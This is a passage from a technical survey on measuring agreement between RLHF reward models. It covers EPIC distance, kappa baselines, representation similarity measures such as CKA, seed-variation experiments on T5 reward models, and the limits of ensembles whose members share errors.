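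The EPIC distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, about 0.22 when it is 0.9, about 0.71 when it is 0, and 1 when it is −1. EPIC is a pseudometric rather than a true metric because two reward functions can give different numbers and still be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this property as ideal for recognising equivalent rewards.

Unlike the rank correlations, EPIC is sensitive to the size of the gaps between scores. If one model scores four answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 0, 1, 2 and 30, the rankings are identical, but the Pearson correlation is 0.81 and the EPIC distance is 0.31. EPIC ignores the overall scale of the scores, but scale matters in RLHF because doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the penalty $\lambda$. Two reward models at distance zero can therefore produce quite different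 policies unless the developers adjust $\lambda$ for each.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. Let $G_A(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects according to A, and let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for the two reward functions. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the typical size of A's rewards and $\gamma$, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. The factor $K$ is the weak point. It must be large enough that $K$ times the coverage distribution is at least as dense as either best policy's behaviour everywhere. If a policy produces some kind of answer 1,000 times as often as the comparison set contains it, $K$ is at least 1,000 and the bound says very little. A small distance on ordinary answers therefore gives little assurance about a policy that optimisation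 has carried far away from them. Learned rewards have a related problem. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), the standardising step evaluates them outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Averaging over answers that real language models wrote to the same prompt should reduce this error.

When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues also suggest using the distance to cluster reward models trained with different methods or data. They think larger clusters "are more likely to be correct", because several methods arrived at a similar result. This inference works only if the methods would tend to make different mistakes, since a cue shared by all the labels could also produce the largest cluster.

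### How much agreement to expect from accuracy alone

Because accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent, raw agreement needs a baseline. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked out the baseline for comparing image classifiers with people. If two models have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ and make their errors independently, they are both right or both wrong on a share

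$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

of the items. When each item is a pair of answers, being both right or both wrong is the same as choosing the same answer. Take two reward models that each match 71.4 per cent of the labels. With independent errors they would agree on $0.714^2 + 0.286^2$, or 59 per cent, of the pairs.

Agreement can fall below 59 per cent. Each model is wrong on 28.6 per cent of the pairs, so if they never err on the same pair, they disagree on 57.2 per cent and agree on 42.8 per cent. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares language models with their compressed versions, proves that the share of items both models get right is at least the sum of their accuracies minus one. For any two models with accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$, Geirhos and colleagues give a minimum agreement of $|p_A + p_B - 1|$ and a maximum of $1 - |p_A - p_B|$.

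They then use Cohen's kappa to express how far the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds the baseline, as a share of the distance from the baseline to perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If the two reward models above agree on 80 per cent of pairs, $\kappa$ is $(0.80 - 0.59)/(1 - 0.59)$, or about 0.51. This estimate is uncertain when the test set is small. With 160 pairs, independent models would agree on about 52 to 67 per cent of pairs in 19 samples out of 20, and the baseline is also an estimate, so Geirhos and colleagues simulated independent observers to find the range of agreement that chance produces.

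Kappa still depends partly on accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa is undefined when both models are perfect, because the formula would divide by zero, and that it can never be high when the accuracies differ substantially. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a ceiling of $(1-d)^2/(1+d^2)$ for an accuracy gap of $d$, which is 0.62 for a gap of 20 points. The ceiling is often lower in practice. Reward models with accuracies of 75 and 95 per cent can agree on at most 80 per cent of pairs, and they would agree on 72.5 per cent if their errors were independent, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.27.

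Kappa can also be positive when the models share no mistakes in reasoning, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose each model is 92.8 per cent accurate on half the pairs and 50 per cent accurate on the other half. Average accuracy is again 71.4 per cent. Even if the models err independently on each kind of pair, they agree on 68 per cent overall, and kappa is 0.22. Noise in the labels has a stronger effect. If raters mislabel 28.6 per cent of pairs, two models that have both learned the true preference perfectly will each appear 71.4 per cent accurate and will always agree. Kappa is then 1, although all the apparent errors come from the raters. Researchers cannot compute the baseline without labels.

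Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and to sixteen image networks, all trained on ImageNet, using altered images such as line drawings and silhouettes. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with other people, but on two of the three kinds of altered image, the networks' consistency with people was close to zero. Separately trained networks can thus share a pattern of errors that the people they are supposed to match do not have.

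### Comparing representations

To compare two models' activations, researchers run the same $n$ texts through both and record one list of activations per text from each model. In a reward model, the obvious activations to record are those of the final layer at the last token of the answer. The lists form a matrix for each model, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each text and a column for each activation. Researchers then subtract each column's average from its entries.

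Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment for this purpose. Its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared products of every column of $X$ with every column of $Y$. It also equals the sum, over all pairs of texts, of the two models' similarities for that pair, multiplied together. CKA therefore measures whether texts that are similar in one model are similar in the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities, and as one of the most widely used measures of its kind. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating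 the activations or multiplying them all by one number leaves it unchanged, while stretching some directions more than others changes it.

A measure could also ignore stretching, since a later layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such measure gives the same result for practically any representation when the network has at least as many activations as there are test answers. A reward model with 4,096 activations would need well over 4,096 test answers. This rules out canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older measure that ignores all invertible linear maps, for many small test sets.

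Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain regions with one another and with computer models. It begins with what *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls a representational dissimilarity matrix, a square table of how different the responses to each two stimuli are. The researcher makes one table per system and correlates their entries:

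$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\left(\{d_X(i,j)\}_{i<j},\; \{d_Y(i,j)\}_{i<j}\right).$$

*Representational geometry* explains that this avoids having to match individual neurons or brain locations with units in the other system. However, the user has to choose the distance $d$. *THINGSvision*, a software package that applies the method to neural networks, offers Euclidean, correlation and cosine distance, among others. The choice of distance can change the result, as can the choice between Pearson's and Spearman's correlation.

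Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at which texts each model places closest together. If $S_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ texts nearest to text $i$ in the first model, the measure is

$$m_{\text{NN}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_X(i) \cap S_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured nearest-neighbour overlap using ten neighbours among about 1,000 inputs, for which chance overlap is about 1 per cent. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend towards alignment. They defend the switch by arguing that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The overlap ignores the order of the neighbours and everything further away. It can also be misleading for reward models. If the test set contains four answers to each prompt, the three nearest neighbours of an answer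 will often be the other three answers to the same prompt, and the overlap will be close to 1 whatever the models have learned about quality.

The Procrustes distance finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other, and records what is left:

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \min_{R^{\top}R=I} \|Y - XR\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*.$$

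The last term is the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$, which measure how strongly the two sets of activations vary together. The distance ignores rotation. Rescaling each matrix first so that $\|X\|_F = \|Y\|_F = 1$ makes it ignore overall size too, and it then ranges from 0 to 2.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The researcher runs a text through the lower layers of model A, applies a fitted linear map and passes the result to the upper layers of model B. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) keeps the map simple so that it can only align the two representations, and measures the stitching penalty, the increase in error over the unaltered model B. A low penalty may not mean that the representations are similar. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks a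 stitch could work well between layers that were far apart. They suspect that the map finds a representation that differs from the one the upper layers normally receive but happens to give similar results.

At the last layer of a reward model, stitching becomes a very weak test. If the map takes A's activations $\phi_A$ to $M\phi_A + c$, then B's output layer gives

$$w_B \cdot (M\phi_A + c) = (M^{\top}w_B)\cdot\phi_A + \text{constant}.$$

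If $M$ is fitted freely, the right-hand side can be any weighted sum of A's activations, so the stitch tests only whether B's score is a linear function of those activations, and no other property of the geometry. When there are fewer answers than activations, a perfect fit nearly always exists, so the researcher must fit $M$ on some answers and test it on others.

### A worked example

Four answers and two features per model are enough to pull score agreement and representation geometry apart. Let

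$$q = (1,1,-1,-1), \quad a = (1,-1,1,-1), \quad b = (1,-1,-1,1).$$

Each list gives one feature's value for the four answers. The feature $q$ represents quality, with the first two answers good and the last two bad. The features $a$ and $b$ represent traits unrelated to quality, such as formality and the use of examples. Each list sums to zero and has a squared length of 4, and the dot product of any two different lists is zero.

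Model A has the features $(q, 3a)$ and model B has $(q, 3b)$. Both use output weights $(1, 0)$, so both give the four answers the scores 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their rewards are identical. For CKA, write the features as the columns of $X$ and $Y$ and multiply:

$$Y^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix} q\cdot q & 3\,q\cdot a \\ 3\,b\cdot q & 9\,b\cdot a \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^{\top}X = Y^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

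The numerator is $4^2 = 16$. Each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{4^2 + 36^2} = \sqrt{1312}$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16}{1312} \approx 0.012.$$

Two reward models that agree perfectly thus have almost the lowest possible CKA, because they place different answers close together. In model A, answer 1 is at $(1, 3)$ and answer 3 is at $(-1, 3)$, a distance of 2, while answer 4 is 6.3 away from answer 1. In model B, answer 4 is close to answer 1 and answer 3 is 6.3 away from it.

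Two models can have the same features, $(q, 3a)$, but opposite output weights, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Their CKA is then $1312/1312 = 1$, but one model ranks answers 1 and 2 highest and the other ranks them lowest.

A third pair of models is closer to what one might see in practice. The two models share one large feature that does not affect their scores, and each has a small feature of its own that determines its score. Let their features be $(a, 3q)$ and $(b, 3q)$, where $q$ is something like topic, and let both models use weights $(1, 0)$. The shared feature contributes $36^2 = 1296$ to the numerator of CKA. CKA is $1296/1312$, or 0.988, although the models' scores, $a$ and $b$, are uncorrelated.

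| Measure | Same reward, different large features | Same features, opposite weights | Same large feature, unrelated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| EPIC distance (0 to 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Linear CKA | 0.012 | 1 | 0.988 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation) | −0.61 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
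| Stitching into the other model's output layer | Exact | Exact | No better than a constant |

CKA, RSA, neighbour overlap and the Procrustes distance give the wrong answer in all three cases if they are used as evidence about scores. Stitching does better on the first and third pairs because it tests only whether the information is present. It misses the reversal in the second pair because it uses the other model's output weights, which are where the two models differ.

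CKA depends heavily on the factor of 3. If the irrelevant features in the first pair are $c$ times as large as $q$, CKA is $1/(1+c^4)$, which is 0.012 for $c = 3$, 0.5 for $c = 1$ and 0.988 for $c = 1/3$. CKA depends on the square of each direction's variance, so a direction with nine times the variance counts 81 times as much.

### Where the similarity measures fail

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether the measures respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. They worked mainly with Google's older BERT language models. One test compared layers across five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. A version of CCA failed because it placed the seventh layer of one model further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA passed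 comfortably, and the Procrustes distance passed less clearly.

CKA failed their other test. They deleted directions from the last layer's activations, starting with those of lowest variance, and after each deletion trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left. They counted a change as detectable once it reached the typical distance between two models with different seeds. CKA did not reach this threshold until 97 per cent of the directions were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing would give 50). The Procrustes distance reached it with about 85 per cent deleted and accuracy at 70 per cent, and the CCA variant with about 55 per cent deleted and accuracy at 75 per cent.

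This matters for reward models because nothing ensures that the activations vary much along $w$. If preference training mainly changes a low-variance direction, CKA could remain near 1 while the rankings change completely. Large activations in a few positions make the problem worse. Huh and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile before comparing language models, which tend to develop extreme outliers. They also averaged activations over all tokens in a text, because the last token alone gave no strong signal when they compared language models with image models. A reward model's score comes from the last token, so averaging would compare activations that the output layer never reads directly.

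Ding and colleagues then tested whether distance between representations predicts differences in behaviour. They used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, which other researchers had fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of unusual sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. For each copy, they used ordinary sentences to measure its distance from the most accurate copy, then compared that distance with its shortfall in accuracy on the unusual sentences. The Spearman correlations were moderate, at 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for the CCA variant. When the pretraining seed varied as well, the correlations fell to between 0.20 and 0.24 on a test involving antonyms and between 0.03 and 0.12 on one involving numbers. This suggests that similar representations on ordinary inputs are a poor guide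 to agreement on unfamiliar ones.

The result also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets. Pairs of models that were very similar or very dissimilar on average stayed so across datasets, but the similarity of pairs in the middle varied a good deal. CKA and RSA agreed closely, so the variation did not come from the choice of measure. The link between similar representations and similar performance was strong on datasets from a single domain and weak on specialised ones such as medical images. A single CKA value for two reward models therefore describes their similarity only on the texts used to compute it. If those texts come from a mixed set of prompts, topic will account for much of the variance, as with the third pair above. Subtracting the average activation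 for each prompt before computing CKA would remove most of the variance due to topic, much as EPIC subtracts each prompt's average score.

### The base-model control

A high similarity between two reward models does not show that preference training made them similar. They may have been just as similar before it, and even untrained networks can score high on CKA. A study of reward models therefore needs to measure the untuned base models as well, on the same texts, at the same layer and the same token position, and compare

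$$\mathrm{CKA}(\text{reward model A}, \text{reward model B}) \quad \text{with} \quad \mathrm{CKA}(\text{base model A}, \text{base model B}).$$

If two base models from different families have a representational similarity of 0.70 and the reward models built on them have a similarity of 0.72, preference training has added very little. A rise from 0.70 to 0.90 would suggest that preference training makes representations more alike. When two reward models share a base model, their similarity starts at exactly 1 and can only fall, so a value of 0.95 after training suggests that their representations changed little and is not evidence of convergence.

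Comparing each reward model with its own base model helps to separate these cases. A reward model whose CKA similarity to its base model is still 0.99 has barely changed in the directions CKA can detect, though the direction that determines its score may have changed a great deal. Even a clear rise in similarity between the reward models may not come from the preferences, because any further training on the same texts could produce it. Training a second set of reward models on the same answers with shuffled labels would show how much of the rise is due to the preferences.

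## Experiments that change only the random seed

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research trained reward models with different random seeds to test whether a base model and its preference data together determine how a reward model ranks answers. The reward models were almost equally accurate but often chose different answers, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

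### Five pretrainings, each fine-tuned five times

They pretrained fifteen T5 models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text. Five had 220 million weights (base), five had 770 million (large) and five had 3 billion (XL). No run got through all of C4, so the pretraining seed determined both a model's starting weights and which part of C4 it was trained on.

They then fine-tuned each of these models with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Of the 300 possible pairs, 50 share a pretraining seed. D'Amour and colleagues had used an earlier version of this design with five BERT models, each fine-tuned twenty times. They found that reliance on stereotypes as a shortcut varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed.

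Two of the tasks used human preferences, between summaries of Reddit posts in TL;DR and between chat answers in Helpfulness. The reward models trained on half of the 44,000 Helpfulness examples. A third task used factual consistency labels instead of preferences, so it has less bearing on whether preference training converges.

Accuracy on held-out labels barely depended on the seed. At the XL size, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4 per cent on TL;DR with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 per cent on Helpfulness with a standard deviation of 0.6. A developer looking only at these figures would have treated the 25 models as interchangeable.

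### How often the models choose the same answer

Eisenstein and colleagues used a language model that had been trained on good examples but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It wrote up to 64 summaries for each TL;DR post and up to 32 answers for each Helpfulness prompt, and each reward model scored them. The table gives the top-1 agreement between pairs of reward models, which is the percentage of posts or prompts for which both gave the same response the highest score.

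| Task and size | Held-out accuracy | Best of 2, same pretraining seed | Best of 2, different pretraining seed | Best of 64 or 32, same pretraining seed | Best of 64 or 32, different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 90.4 | 81.1 | 58.9 | 30.3 |
| TL;DR, large | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 88.6 | 78.0 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| TL;DR, XL | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 43.3 | 26.2 |
| Helpfulness, base | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 88.5 | 80.5 | 54.8 | 31.8 |
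| Helpfulness, large | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 87.4 | 81.0 | 50.6 | 32.4 |
| Helpfulness, XL | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 86.0 | 81.2 | 46.6 | 34.5 |

All the agreement rates are well above chance, which is 50 per cent for the best of 2, 3.1 per cent for the best of 32 and 1.6 per cent for the best of 64. But two XL models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries from 64 candidates almost three times in four. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often in every comparison, so preference training did not erase the differences from pretraining.

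### How much the disagreements cost

The study's appendix has the figures needed to judge how serious these disagreements are, in tables captioned "agreement" that contain average scores. At the XL size on TL;DR, the average summary scored 0.67. A reward model's highest-scoring summary out of 64 received 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining seed and 2.35 from models with a different one.

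Models with a different pretraining seed therefore scored the chosen summary 1.68 points above an average one, which is 76 per cent of the 2.21 points given by the model that chose it. This was about 0.53 points below the score they gave their own top-scoring summaries. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater would prefer a model's top-scoring summary to the chosen one 63 per cent of the time, and to an average one 90 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement is thus about which of several good summaries is best.

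The share of the improvement that also appears in other models' scores hardly depends on the number of candidates. For XL models with different pretraining seeds, it was 76 per cent with both 2 and 64 summaries, and in the other five rows of the table it fell by less than four percentage points. Top-1 agreement falls so steeply because a larger pool contains more candidates that score close to the best one. Eisenstein and colleagues describe disagreement as growing with optimisation. The gap in measured improvement does grow, from 0.15 to 0.53 points, but it stays about the same in proportion to the improvement.

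That share also gives an estimate of how strongly the models' scores correlate. Suppose that two reward models' scores for the answers to one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and correlation $\rho$. If $y_A$ is model A's favourite and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average scores, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_B(y_A)] - \mu_B = \rho\,\left(\mathbb{E}[r_A(y_A)] - \mu_A\right),$$

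so the share of the improvement that B sees is $\rho$ itself. The same assumption predicts how often the two models agree on a pair:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

For XL models choosing between two summaries, the share was 0.76 with different pretraining seeds and 0.90 with the same seed. The formula gives agreement of 78 and 86 per cent for these shares, close to the observed 78.1 and 85.9 per cent. The normal approximation evidently works well for these data.

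One can treat each model's score as the sum of three uncorrelated parts: one shared by all 25 models, one shared by models with the same pretraining seed, and one specific to a single fine-tuning run. The correlation between models with different pretraining seeds then equals the first part's share of the variance, and the correlation between models with the same pretraining seed equals the combined share of the first two parts. The best-of-2 figures give these shares, in per cent (one row adds up to 101 because of rounding).

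| Task and size | Common to all 25 models | Due to the pretraining seed | Due to the fine-tuning seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 83 | 13 | 5 |
| TL;DR, large | 76 | 17 | 7 |
| TL;DR, XL | 76 | 14 | 10 |
| Helpfulness, base | 81 | 12 | 7 |
| Helpfulness, large | 82 | 10 | 8 |
| Helpfulness, XL | 82 | 8 | 10 |

About four-fifths of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt is therefore common to every run. At least for answers like these, the runs do not fill gaps in the preference data in entirely different ways. The shared variation does not necessarily reflect quality, however, because all 25 models had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and labels, and any of these could have given them the same mistaken preference.

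### Larger models did not agree more

Agreement between models with different pretraining seeds did not clearly rise with model size, although a defender of natural abstractions might expect bigger networks to have sharper concepts and therefore agree more. Between the base and XL sizes, agreement fell from 30 to 26 per cent on TL;DR and rose from 32 to 35 per cent on Helpfulness. Each figure depends on only five pretraining runs, so these changes could be chance.

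The clearest trend, however, is that agreement among models with the same pretraining seed fell with each increase in size, from 59 to 43 per cent on TL;DR and from 55 to 47 per cent on Helpfulness. In the three-part breakdown, the fine-tuning seed's share of the variance doubled on TL;DR. On Helpfulness, it was slightly larger than the pretraining seed's at the XL size.

The cause is unclear. A larger network may have more ways to fit the same comparisons. Training settings may also matter, since Eisenstein and colleagues list one learning rate for all three sizes on each preference task, and a rate that suits a small network can make a large one's training more erratic. More preference data might reduce the share of the disagreement due to the fine-tuning seed. The experiment did not vary the amount of data, so it does not show how much disagreement would remain with ten times as many comparisons.

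These are small models from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained two years later had 7 to 70 billion weights, and a trend across three smaller sizes is a poor guide to how models that large behave.

### More agreement than accuracy alone implies?

Two reward models that are each 71.4 per cent accurate would agree on 59 per cent of pairs if their errors were independent. The XL models agreed on 78 per cent of TL;DR pairs with different pretraining seeds and on 86 per cent with the same seed. Taken at face value, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.46 and 0.65, respectively, so the models share many of their apparent errors.

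Noise in the labels could account for much of that. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a single reward model on a still larger T5, which matched 79.5 per cent of the held-out TL;DR labels. If label errors are random, they can therefore affect at most about 20.5 per cent of pairs, since even a perfect model would get those wrong. Suppose the rate is that high. An XL model that matches 71.4 per cent of the labels would then be right about the true preference on a share $t$ of pairs, where

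$$0.795\,t + 0.205\,(1-t) = 0.714,$$

which gives $t = 0.86$. Two such models with independent errors would agree on $0.86^2 + 0.14^2$, or about 76 per cent, of pairs. Depending on the amount of noise, the baseline is anywhere from 59 to 76 per cent, and agreement of 78 per cent is either far above it or barely above it.

The inputs also differ, since the accuracy figures come from pairs that people had rated and the agreement figures come from unlabelled pairs that one language model wrote. Two samples from the same model may be closer in quality than the responses in a rated pair, which would make the reward models less accurate on them and lower the baseline towards 50 per cent. If the samples were easier to tell apart, the baseline would be higher. The comparison makes shared errors likely among models with the same pretraining seed, but it can't establish how common they are among the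 others.

### Agreement while a policy trains against one model

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured agreement between reward models during reinforcement learning on TL;DR. They trained each policy against a single reward model for 20,000 steps, varying the KL penalty $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5 across runs. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each validation post and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings that pairs of reward models gave them.

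The average correlation fell as training went on. It fell most when $\lambda$ was low, which lets the policy move furthest from its starting point, and it was substantially lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that the preference data leave the reward underspecified on the kind of text that optimisation produces, then tested whether combining several reward models would help.

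Their explanation fits the theory, but part of the fall in agreement could occur because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike. If the five summaries for a post are nearly equal in quality, tiny differences in score decide their order. Two reward models could then rank the five quite differently while still agreeing that all of them are much better, or much worse, than the summaries from the start of training. Ranking early and late summaries together would help separate the two causes. If the models disagreed about whether the late summaries were better, their learned targets would differ in a way that matters for training.

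### Seed studies since 2023

Few later experiments appear to vary only a reward model's seed, and they provide less evidence about rankings. In 2025, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different base models, data, training settings and seeds. They did not isolate the effect of the seed, but two pairs of runs have identical listed settings. On RewardBench 2, the pair built on Tulu, an 8-billion-weight model, scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the pair built on Llama 8B Instruct scored 72.9 and 71.9.

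In both pairs, the run with the lower benchmark score produced the better policy under PPO, by 0.8 points for Tulu and 1.3 for Llama. Differences this small may be noise in the PPO runs. The results suggest that overall scores vary little between repeated runs of models with 8 billion weights, as they did for T5. They don't show how often the two models in a pair chose the same answer.

A more direct attempt is *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), which describes ten independently trained reward models that disagree substantially. However, the ten models share everything except their output layers. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model, based on Google's Gemma-2B-IT, on about 50,000 comparisons merged from eight public datasets. They then added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten output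 layers, each with 2,048 weights. The experiment therefore isolates the last step of the calculation, the choice of $w$ in $r = w \cdot h$.

Banerjee and colleagues computed the variance of the ten scores for each preferred answer in the four main sections of the original RewardBench. The median variance was above 3.8 in every section, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers also varied considerably across the ten output layers. They take this variation as evidence of real disagreement.

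If the gap between two answers' scores varies across output layers, the layers differ by more than a constant offset, but they may still rank the answers the same way. For example, one layer might score the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other answer and another layer might score it 6 points higher, yet both rank it first. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how often the ten layers ranked a pair differently.

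Much of the variance may also be left over from the random starting weights rather than reflect what the data leave open. With the network frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of $w$, so training cannot get stuck in separate local minima. With tens of thousands of noisy comparisons and only 2,048 weights to fit, the ten output layers should end up close together if they train for long enough. But they trained for only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. The optimiser changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a typical weight could move by about 0.02 at most, and common software starts such weights at random values of about that size.

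Research on other language model behaviours fits the T5 results better. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of models trained to refuse harmful requests, cites several earlier findings that models differing only in training seed reach nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual predictions. It also describes PolyPythias, a 2025 suite of language models pretrained many times on the same text with different seeds. Fine-tuning each of those models several times on the same preference data would repeat the T5 experiment on the decoder architecture most current language models use.

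## Ensembles and the errors their members share

Disagreement between reward models can reveal mistakes. If one model gives an answer a far higher score than four others do, the high score is probably wrong, and a developer who had only that model would have no way to notice. Developers therefore combine several reward models into an ensemble, hoping to limit overoptimisation, in which a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its real quality stops improving or falls. An ensemble doesn't protect against mistakes that all its members make.

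### Combining five scores

Suppose five reward models give answer A the scores 3.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, and all five give answer B a score of 0.6. The common rules for combining these scores lead to different choices.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | −0.10 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.32 | 0.60 | B |

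Under the mean, one outlying score is enough for A to win. The median does not depend on how extreme the outlier is. The minimum is more cautious, but one faulty low score can make a good answer lose. Subtracting the standard deviation penalizes spread and can put the result below the lowest individual score, as it does here. A higher score from one model can even lower the combined score. If the first model gave A 4.0 instead of 3.0, A's combined score would fall from −0.32 to −0.51.

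In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) subtract a multiple of the variance instead. With a multiplier of 0.5, A would score 0.17 and lose to B. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so the right multiplier depends on the scale of the scores.

### What averaging can remove

Write the score from member $m$ as $q + e_m$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality and $e_m$ is the member's error. Suppose that every error has variance $\sigma^2$ across the answers to a prompt and that any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error over $M$ members adds up $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances:

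$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{M^2}\left[M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

When the errors of five reward models have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging their scores leaves 68 per cent of a single model's error variance. With a correlation of 0.2, it leaves 36 per cent. Adding members reduces only the variance from errors they don't share, so even a thousand members with a correlation of 0.6 would leave 60 per cent, far more than five members with a correlation of 0.2.

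*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) restates this as the number of independent models that would do equally well, which is $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$ for $M$ members with correlation $\rho$. Five members do as well as about 1.5 independent models when the correlation is 0.6, and about 2.8 when it is 0.2.

To see what happens to a shared error, split each member's error into a part $c$ common to all members and an independent part $u_m$ of its own. Then

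$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{variance among the scores}] = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Averaging the members' scores does not reduce the error they share, and their disagreement does not reveal it. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone could reveal it. If the true quality of some answers were higher by any amount $h$, and every member's error on them were lower by $h$, all the scores would stay the same. For example, if five reward models each give long answers two extra points, we cannot tell from their scores whether long answers are better or all five models are wrong about length. That requires other evidence, such as new human judgements or questions with checkable answers.

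Optimisation magnifies the remaining error, because the answer with the highest score is more likely than others to have a score that is too high. If large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, the highest score among $K$ candidates overstates that answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\log K}$ on average, ignoring any constant offset for the prompt. For 64 candidates, this limit is $2.9\sigma$ with a single reward model, $2.4\sigma$ with five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, and $1.7\sigma$ with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

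Reward models from independent training runs can still share errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how fast an ensemble average converges when its members are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. But the average converges to the typical result of the training procedure. If that procedure usually produces a reward model that overrates confident answers, averaging more runs reduces the effect of random differences between them but does not remove the shared error.

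### Ensembles trained on human preferences

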